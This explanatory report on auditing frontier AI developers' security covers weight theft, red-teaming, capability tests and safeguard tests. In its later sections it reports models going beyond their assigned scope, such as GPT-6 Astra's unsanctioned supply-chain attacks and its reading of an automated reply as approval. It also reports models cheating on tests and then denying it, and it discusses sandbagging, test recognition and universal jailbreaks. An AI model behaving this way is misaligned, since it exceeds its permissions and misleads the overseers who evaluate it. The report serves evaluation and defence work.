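False alarms matter more because the agencies recommend that companies give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, or answers from a weaker model, without telling them. Companies are supposed to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a detector may fail to identify them. An auditor whose test accounts get worse answers could conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Before testing the model, the auditor should get written confirmation that those accounts won't get worse answers, then send the same questions from the test accounts and from inside the company and compare the scores.

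### Whether distillation makes weight security pointless

Spending heavily to guard a model's weights may seem wasteful if a rival can copy its abilities for the price of some subscriptions. The agencies say that distillation lets Chinese companies develop models much faster and at lower cost. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

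A distilled model may appear to equal the original, while Brown and colleagues say that distilled models typically fall well short. Both claims are weak evidence because neither comes with a measurement of the gap. A good experiment would train one student model on a frontier model's answers and an identical one without them, then compare both with the frontier model on tasks not used in training.

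In a related experiment, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what customers normally see. After the first stage of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually had better cyber skills. After further training, it was ahead only when both students could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind when they had less (OKDiario, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, 2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore helps less consistently than the providers' efforts might suggest. But comparing the two students doesn't measure how far either falls short of the teacher.

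Even if the gap between a distilled copy and the original were small, developers would have good reasons to guard weights. Distillation can copy only a model the attacker can query, so a developer's unreleased and restricted models, which may be its most dangerous, are largely out of reach. The attacker also needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it, while a weight thief needs neither. A company that notices distillation can also cut off access before the copy learns much more.

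The objection is strongest for models that have long been on public sale. If a distiller publishes its student model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, criminals who could never have trained such a model can download it. An auditor should check whether any open-weight model already has the ability that makes the developer's model dangerous. If so, stealing the developer's weights would add little to the danger for the public. Otherwise, distillation is not a reason to guard the weights less.

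### What the chip protects

Anyone who shares a machine with a model may learn about it without reading its files, through a side-channel attack. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which an attacker on the same server recovered the size of every hidden layer this way. The simplest defence is to keep other customers' programs off machines that hold the weights. An auditor can check this in the records of what ran on each server.

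The machine's administrators are harder to exclude. Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but the machine has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are in use. On Nvidia's H100, the serving program runs in a protected area of an ordinary Intel or AMD processor, the data travels to the AI chip encrypted, and the chip blocks outside requests to read its memory. A cloud administrator who controls all the other software on the machine should then see only encrypted data. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, which sits inside the same sealed package as its processor.

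This protection is much weaker against someone who can open the server. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against attacks that attach equipment to the memory connections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published such an attack, TEE.fail, using less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted secret keys from protected processors and could forge proof that a machine was secure, including proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its confidential mode. StackWarp, an attack published by the German research centre CISPA in January 2026, needed no physical access. It let a hostile operator of the host machine interfere with protected programs on AMD processors, and AMD issued patches.

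The proof that TEE.fail could forge, called attestation, is a statement signed by the chip describing what it is running. From a genuine statement, an auditor can verify the type of chip, the version of its built-in software, whether confidential mode is on, and a fingerprint of the program that started. The auditor should supply a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. Attestation can't show that the program is free of flaws, that nobody has attached equipment to the server, or that no other server holds the weights.

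Attestation protects the weights only if the service that holds the decryption key checks it. To test this, the auditor has the developer change one harmless line of the serving program, run the changed program on a spare machine and request the key. The service should refuse because the program's fingerprint no longer matches. It should also refuse a machine with outdated chip software, such as one without AMD's patches.

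The auditor then compares the statements with the list of copies. If 64 servers hold the weights but only 60 can produce a valid statement, an administrator may be able to read the weights on the other four. All 64 still need locked cabinets, cameras and a record of everyone who opens the cabinets, because a technician with the right equipment may be able to defeat the protection even on a server that produces a valid statement.

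## Attacking the company with permission

A company can pass separate tests of its logins, network limits and chips and still have its weights stolen, because a thief can combine small weaknesses in systems that different teams manage. A contractor's stolen password and a forgotten backup may each be a minor problem, but together they can give a thief access to the weights. A security red team looks for such combinations, with written permission from management.

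### Setting up the attack

The team needs something it can safely steal, so the developer makes a dummy file of the same size and format as the weights, stores it with the same encryption and permissions, and hides a random code in it. The team succeeds if it can read the code. It doesn't have to send the whole file out, because the transfer test with dummy weights covers that. The auditor should compare the permissions on the dummy and the real file before and after the attack, since the developer may be tempted to guard the dummy better.

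The team should imitate the attacker that matches the security level the developer claims, so a claim of SL3 requires imitating an OC3 attacker. Two people with ordinary tools and two weeks can imitate an OC2 attacker at best, even if the contract describes them as OC3. The team should also use AI agents, because real attackers do. Meserole (2026), who heads the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used agents throughout their cyberattacks.

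The auditor then decides where the team starts. A team that starts as an outsider tests how hard it is to get in, while one that starts with a supplier's login or an ordinary employee's account tests what stops someone already inside. Criminals can search for months for one careless supplier, but a red team usually can't, so giving it the supplier's login on the first day leaves it more time for the part of the attack closer to the weights.

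Written rules list the systems, buildings and people the team may attack. They should forbid the team to read customers' conversations, disrupt the service, or threaten or bribe real employees. (An employee who has agreed in advance can play the bribed insider.) The developer can't give permission to attack another company's computers, so each vendor has to agree. The team logs everything it does, with times, because the auditor will later compare the log with the developer's alarms.

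Only a small control group inside the company should know about the attack. If the staff who watch the network know, they will watch more closely than usual. The control group has to include someone who can tell the red team from a real intruder and stop the staff from calling the police about the red team.

The team should stop if it endangers the service, comes across customers' data or finds signs of a real intruder. After it reads the code, it should keep its access and act like a thief copying the file, so that the auditor can measure how long the company takes to notice and lock it out. If the company catches the team on the second day, the control group can let it start again from further inside, and the auditor records that as a separate attempt.

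### What RAND asks for at each level

RAND makes its tests stricter at each security level, and each level includes the tests of those below.

| Level | Main tests |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own staff look for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm reviews and attacks the system before anyone considers it secure; the company pays outsiders who report flaws; its security team sends staff fake phishing messages |
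| SL3 | The security team attacks continuously, testers try to get into the buildings, and an elite outside team attacks with substantial funding |
| SL4 | The outside team has a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; testers also start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways out |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists searches for unknown flaws in the software and hardware the company relies on |

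The biggest step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND wants the SL3 team to include people who have found and exploited serious flaws before, often at organisations such as Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team gets the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any other access it requests to test other parts of the system. It pays special attention to the interface staff use to work with the weights and the logins that protect that interface.

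Giving the attackers the plans is more realistic than it may seem, because a disgruntled engineer already has many of them and a patient outsider may work out the rest. A defence that fails once the attacker has read the code would not stop an insider.

From SL3 upwards, RAND requires independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system's security. Suppose each of two independent layers stops nine attacks in ten. Only one attack in 100 gets through both, so a team that has to beat both would need about 100 attempts, on average, to succeed once. If the developer switches off one layer for the test, the team needs about ten attempts to get through the other. Testing layers separately therefore finds flaws much faster. It can also reveal that the layers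 aren't independent, for instance because the same administrator can turn off both.

At SL4 a program inside the protected environment keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. This practice, sometimes called blue-dye testing, can catch a mistake in the network settings on the day someone makes it, whereas a yearly red team might find it 11 months later. RAND adds little red-teaming at SL5, probably because no private team can convincingly imitate a top-priority operation by a major state. To support a claim of SL5, an auditor has to rely much more on the design.

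### How regulators test banks

AI developers can borrow the rules for such attacks from banking, which has had them for years. In 2013 the Bank of England created CBEST, in which testers attack a financial firm's live systems using scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers. *TLPT, CBEST and TIBER-EU* calls it the first regulator-led framework to require such tests, and describes how it led to TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank introduced in 2018, and then to binding EU law.

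According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test involves the regulator, a control group inside the firm, a threat intelligence provider and a penetration testing provider, which attacks systems to find flaws. The regulators agree on a list of firms to test. They can also request a test after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself.

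The process begins with scoping. The intelligence provider then studies who might attack the firm and how, before the testers attack it. Afterwards, the firm plans its repairs and the regulator follows up on them. An AI developer could copy most of this. The intelligence phase would be especially useful because without it, the red team tends to use the methods it knows best, and weight thieves may use different ones.

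Under STAR-FS, a related UK scheme, a firm can also have its own threat intelligence assessed. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024) puts this assessment after the attack, so that the questions don't alert staff outside the control group to it.

EU law requires some financial firms to undergo these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets criteria for choosing the firms, standards for using a firm's own staff as testers, and requirements for scope, methods, results and repairs. It also provides for mutual recognition, so one authority can accept a test done under another. A similar arrangement would help AI developers with data centres in several countries, who may not want several governments to attack the same servers.

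CREST, a body that accredits security testers, says its guidance for financial firms helps those overseeing a security test check whether it covered the agreed scope, used qualified people and credible intelligence, and produced what the firm needs for repairs and reporting. An auditor can ask an AI developer for evidence on the same points before reading any result.

Years of testing haven't made banks secure. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who counts 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, about 36 per test. A tactic is one part of an attack, so these weren't 469 complete break-ins. He says many firms still fail to detect attacks and respond effectively. He calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with automated checks and their own testing.

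AI developers can tolerate fewer such weaknesses than banks, because they can't recover stolen weights the way a bank can often recover some of its stolen money.

### Break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI

In early October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic it had got into the company's internal systems. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws, and not as a hired red team. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says the programme has one part for technical flaws and another, by invitation only, for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards across most harmful requests.

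Cathedral's researchers first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through business software made by other companies in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, the messages included discussions of advanced AI models.

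The agents may have been much better hackers than the people, but they also had an easier target, so the comparison doesn't show whether skill or the easier target mattered more.

Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and contact details for some customers and partners, but no source code or weights. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic also says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies have an interest in their version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity and has contracts with three US federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

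Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers, though he also said connections to such software were an acute problem for the whole industry.

Cathedral's access to Slack was serious even without the weights. thezvi says OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on Slack and calls this the scariest of the recent hacks. Staff discuss research methods there, and a thief who reads their messages may learn who can approve a copy of the weights and how to impersonate them. The incident is weak evidence about how secure the weights are, because nobody has said publicly how hard Cathedral tried to reach them.

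OpenAI had a similar experience with Hacktron AI, the firm that reached its shared code repository. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude and got into the repository less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw. OpenAI paid it $6,500. That is a reasonable reward for a few days' work, but it wouldn't pay for the long, expensive attack that RAND has in mind at SL3. Bounty hunters also choose their own targets, so a year without reported flaws may only mean that nobody tried the hard targets.

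Developers publish much less about attacks they commission themselves. In his testimony, Meserole listed penetration testing and red-teaming among the foundations of AI security but gave no results. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, may mention that outsiders tested the company's security. That is useful only if readers also learn where the testers started, how long they had, what was off limits and how far they got.

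### Reading the result

Suppose a developer that claims SL3 commissions a 60-day attack from three starting positions.

| Where the team started | Furthest point reached | First alarm | Team locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, with no access | An employee's email on day 6 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| A contractor's login | The code in the dummy file on day 9 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
| A researcher's account | The approved interface to the weights on day 1 | None | Never |

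The contractor's route is the obvious failure. How bad it is depends on whether a thief could have finished copying the weights before the company reacted. The company stops the theft only if

time to alarm + time from alarm to lockout < time to reach the weights + time to copy them out

The left side is 12 days, and the thief reached the file after nine, which leaves three days for copying. If checks on the model's answers limit the thief to 5 gigabytes a day, as in the earlier example, the thief can take 15 gigabytes, about a quarter of the compressed weights. Without such checks, three days is far more than the thief needs. The developer therefore needs to close the route and cut both of its reaction times.

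In the researcher's row, the team spent 60 days trying to get around the interface and nobody noticed. The row may look like a pass because the team never got the code, but a real employee could keep trying for years. The auditor should therefore report the lack of an alarm as a failure of detection.

An alarm counts only if someone acts on it. The auditor should compare the company's alerts with the team's log, action by action, and measure the time to lockout up to the point when the team has lost all its access, because closing one stolen account doesn't help if the team has already made another. Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access "the same day". It hasn't published when the agents first got in or how much of their activity its monitoring missed, so outsiders can't work out how long detection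 or lockout took.

The next test shows whether the repairs worked. Anthropic sensibly switched off the affected services until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, but an auditor would want someone to try the same route again. If the same flaw comes back a year later, the company probably fixed one case and left the cause. Banks have this problem too. Intertek's *Threat-Led Cyber Security Testing*, which summarises the lessons in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), says recent tests of financial firms consistently found fundamental flaws. AI developers could jointly publish similar lessons, such as how often testers got in through a supplier, without revealing whose supplier it was.

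### When the red team fails

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a team with a 30 per cent chance of reaching the dummy file will still fail seven times out of ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a team's chance is below 20 per cent, a developer would need 14 failures in a row by equally good teams working independently. Developers are unlikely to pay for that many attacks, and their systems would have changed long before the last one.

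Repeating the attack won't reveal routes that the rules exclude. If Cathedral had stopped after its days attacking Anthropic's own software, it would have had nothing to report, even though the way in through the suppliers already existed. Similarly, a red team that is allowed to attack only computers won't discover that someone can hide a recorder in a conference room, as an engineer allegedly did at OpenAI.

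Some exclusions are hard to avoid. A cloud company may refuse to let one customer's red team attack servers that it shares with others, and the team should not blackmail a real engineer. The auditor can partly make up for this by assuming that the excluded attack has worked. The developer gives the team the access that a hacked supplier or a bribed engineer would have, and the team continues from there. This tests how well the developer limits the damage, but not how easily a thief could get that far.

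The developer can also negotiate a contractual right to test its suppliers, or ask for the results of a supplier's own tests and check that they covered the systems the developer uses. Buildings are easier to test, because the developer can usually commission a separate attempt to get into its own offices and data centres. RAND expects such an attempt from SL3 upwards.

A red-team report should state what the team did not test next to the result. "The team did not reach the weights in 60 days" will reassure a board much more than it should if the board learns only from a footnote 30 pages later that the test excluded the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers.

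## Red-teaming the model without and with its safeguards

A security red team can find out whether a thief could reach the weights, but not how much harm the thief could do with them. Testers measure that potential harm by running a capability test on a version of the model without safeguards. They also run a safeguard test on the released product to see what a determined customer could get out of it.

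### Removing the safeguards

The developer can switch off the filters because they are separate programs from the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asks developers to do this for its cyber tests. OpenAI says AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on one of OpenAI's models "to measure underlying capability".

Refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the weights. The developer usually trains a version of the model that answers everything, much as a thief would. The auditor then has to check that the refusals are gone, because a refused task and a failed task both score zero. Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks and refuses 30. Its score is 42 per cent, but it solved 60 per cent of the tasks it attempted. The extra training may also have made the model less capable, so the auditor should give the original and retrained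 versions an ordinary maths or programming test and compare the scores.

A thief can also teach the model things that the developer left out. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive further training. If a developer relies on such filtering, its capability test should include some retraining on data that a thief could plausibly get.

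### Getting the model's best performance

A model may fail a task only because it had poor tools or too little time. Testers therefore try to draw out its best performance, a practice they call elicitation. Subject specialists rewrite the instructions, give the model the software a professional would use, let it check its own work, and study its failures to see what would have helped.

Limiting how many tokens a model can use can affect the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests that limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. Without the limit, it always solved the sixth too. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over the years, and acknowledges that it understates what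 they can do. An auditor deciding how well to guard the weights should use the result without the limit, because a thief can use as many tokens as the hardware allows.

The thief can also try the same task repeatedly. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, five independent attempts give it an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor should ask for the success rate at several numbers of attempts and, if it is still rising at the largest number, treat that rate as a minimum.

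Old test questions can make a model look more capable than it is, because it may have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so its advantage was probably real.

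Finally, testers have to compare the model with what criminals can already get. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, stealing a new closed model gives a thief about half a year's advantage in hacking over anyone who can download an open one. The gap may change, and AISI warns that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

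### What the hacking tests of 2026 found

AISI's most realistic hacking tests use cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it and averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better and was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment.

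AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The earlier ranges had a route for the model to find, but the designers deliberately left none in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it anyway, with their cyber safeguards off.

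| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

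The run counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of the reasons. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security staff watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the network settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. So the result doesn't show that the models could have got into the network from outside or escaped an alert security team.

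Other features made the result an underestimate. The models worked alone, and AISI thinks that a human guide, better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their performance. The result also depended heavily on how long the models could run. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, so the model would have failed most of them if AISI had stopped every run after a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

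Results on real software were more mixed than the perfect score on one range. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes giving the model objectives on real systems with no planted flaws. The model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software, but it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the hardest category.

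In 2024, RAND's experts estimated what each grade of attacker could do. With a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, free of its safeguards, a modest criminal group can probably do some things that the experts expected only from a stronger attacker. An auditor who relies on the 2024 estimates should check whether they still hold for attackers with current models.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Capability tests measure what a model can do when told to. In September 2026, AISI instead tested whether models would attack systems outside the limits of their assignment, as agents in several real tests had already done.

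AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would go beyond a hacking exercise it was given. A second AI system simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so that nothing the model did could cause harm. The most concerning behaviour was the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

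Unclear instructions don't fully explain the result. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside the permitted scope after the researchers rewrote the instructions to limit it to the listed local systems. The model often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

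These percentages don't measure how good the models are at supply-chain attacks, because a simulated target may be easier to compromise than a real one. They matter for the release decision because an ordinary customer could trigger this behaviour without meaning harm, though OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it.

The same tendency can spoil a capability test. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, by doing something out of scope or expressly forbidden. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, and the models often denied it afterwards. AISI staff therefore read the records of its published capability tests by hand, to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. An auditor should ask for the same review and should note how the model cheated,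 because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it can do so, even though it hasn't shown that it can do the assigned task.

### Biology, and what to do with an unclear result

Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let anyone make a real pathogen to see whether the model helped. They use substitute tests instead, and the results have differed depending on the test.

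Knowledge tests give the most alarming results. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's science ministry (DSIT), summarises AISI's findings up to 2025. AI systems outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 found much less. Its 153 participants, all novices, attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. One group could use the internet and the AI models of the time, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual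 tasks. For example, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent without AI, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

The trial can't rule out that the models helped. Only about nine participants finished the core tasks, so it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about a model released a year later, and no evidence about what a trained biologist could do with one.

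A developer needs to choose a rule for interpreting such results before seeing them. Suppose its policy requires stronger security for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The best estimate from the trial is below that threshold, but the top of the range is above it. Under a cautious rule, the developer treats the model as over the threshold until the whole range is below it. Anthropic followed roughly this rule when it applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4. In its own trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on their plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet, so the company couldn't rule out the need for stronger protection.

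The cautious rule will sometimes make a developer protect a harmless model more than necessary. But it also gives the developer a reason to run larger trials, since more participants narrow the range. If the developer could assume that a model was safe until a trial showed otherwise, it could pass most easily by running a trial too small to show that the model was dangerous.

### How long the safeguards last

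In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests of a certain kind. Someone planning an attack with a biological weapon needs answers to many questions. If each question requires a new jailbreak, the model may be harder to use than a textbook, but a universal jailbreak removes that obstacle for the whole project.

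Testers start with a private list of questions that cover the main stages of a harmful project. They count a jailbreak as universal if it gets useful answers to most or all of the questions. Because skilled people can eventually get past nearly any safeguard, testers usually measure how many hours of expert work the first success takes.

In 2024 Anthropic red-teamed a model protected by a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers on a large scale. It offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built one that increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and in February 2025 it opened a public demonstration with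 eight levels. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700 hours of red-teaming averaged 11 hours per person, and many of the participants were probably not experts, so the total is weaker evidence than it sounds. A small team that works on one model for weeks learns from its own failed attempts in a way that hundreds of people working separately can't.

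AISI uses such a team. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, which DSIT describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. This is progress from a very low base. If finding a jailbreak took ten minutes on the earlier model, it took just under seven hours on the later one, or about one working day. AISI could still get past the safeguards on every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

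Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, an auditor should ask how much the search costs and how many requests it takes, because a company can detect and ban an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests. Developers often exempt testers from bans, which is sensible for testing the filters, but some of the testing should use ordinary customer accounts so that it tests the bans too.

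Developers also compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. This comparison shows that the safeguards have improved, but an auditor also needs to know how long they would withstand an attack.

### Severity, repairs and false refusals

Not every answer that gets past the filters is dangerous. Someone who knows the subject has to grade each one, preferably without knowing which version of the model produced it. A simple scale might have four grades:

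- The model refuses, or gives an answer with no relevant content.
- It gives general information that any textbook contains.
- It gives specific help, but with errors that would make the work fail.
- It gives correct help that would save a capable person significant time.

An auditor should count the last two grades separately. A confident but wrong answer may set a novice back, though an expert might spot the error and use the rest.

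When testers find a jailbreak, the developer repairs the safeguards and someone has to test them again. The invented virology model from the opening section gave useful help on 310 of 400 dangerous requests without its safeguards and on 2 with them. Testers got those 2 by asking directly. A specialist then spends 26 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and finds one.

| Version of the safeguards | Work needed for a universal jailbreak | Dangerous requests answered with the best method found | Harmless biology questions refused |
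|---|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 26 hours | 240 of 400 | 8 of 1,000 |
| After a narrow repair | 4 more hours | 150 of 400 | 9 of 1,000 |
| After a broad repair | None found in 200 hours | 3 of 400 | 70 of 1,000 |

The narrow repair blocked the wording the specialist had reported but not the idea behind it, so the jailbreak worked again after a small change. If the auditor had repeated only the original jailbreak, the repair would have looked complete. The retest should therefore include variations, ideally written by a tester who hasn't seen how the repair works.

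The broad repair worked much better, but the model now refuses 7 per cent of harmless biology questions. Some of the students, doctors and vaccine researchers who ask them will move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A developer under pressure from these customers may quietly loosen the filters after the audit. The auditor should therefore measure jailbreaks and false refusals on the same version, and record the settings. In Anthropic's two rounds, the version that nobody broke also refused too much.

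### What ten failures prove

Most of these tests involve few attempts, so their results are easy to misread. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak ten times and fails every time. If the true success rate were 26 per cent, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore conclude only that the true rate is below about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A jailbreak that works one time in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11 per cent of the time.

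For n attempts without a success, the highest true rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failures | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same reasoning applies to hours of work. If experts find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 200 hours is compatible with an average of one every 67 hours. The broad repair in the example may therefore be much weaker than that result suggests.

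Successes leave a similar uncertainty. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten, which is compatible with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the newer checkpoint's better score could have been luck. It also finished Cooling Tower, which the first version could not, and this is better evidence that it had improved. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are more informative, because they put its true rate on that test, as AISI had set it up, above about 78 per cent.

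The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do. Ten attempts by one tester with one idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt, because they will all fail if the idea is bad. A real attacker who fails ten times will probably try something else. Even a low success rate can produce many successes on a popular product. If a jailbreak works one time in 1,000 and people try it 100,000 times, about 100 attempts will succeed.

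### Models that recognise a test, and models that change

All these results rest on the assumption that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. AISI says the main limitation of its September result is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed the simulation. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because it believes that nothing is real.

Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which its engineers put an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

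Test recognition is especially troublesome when measuring capability, because a model that knows what the test is for could fail on purpose, and this would look like a lack of ability. Researchers call this sandbagging. One check is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few correct solutions. If its score on other tasks then rises sharply, this suggests it already had the ability, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill. But a small rise doesn't prove that the model was trying, and researchers have not settled on a reliable method. AISI compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in December 2025.

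The auditor can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its behaviour in runs with and without such remarks, though the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it attacks in 5 per cent of the runs where it mentions a test and 30 per cent of the others, the average of the two rates is of little use.

A test also goes out of date if the model changes afterwards. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates even without a new release. Testers often receive an early version because they need weeks to test it and the developer is still training the model. The developer may then train the model further, give it a new tool or let it work for longer, any of which can make it more capable. The developer may also change a filter, which can weaken the safeguards.

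At the time of the test, the auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the weights and the settings of every filter, and later compare them with those of the version on sale. If anything differs, the developer should explain what changed, and testers should repeat a sample of the tasks that the earlier version narrowly failed, because those are the most likely to reveal an improvement. Repeating 20 of them takes days rather than weeks.

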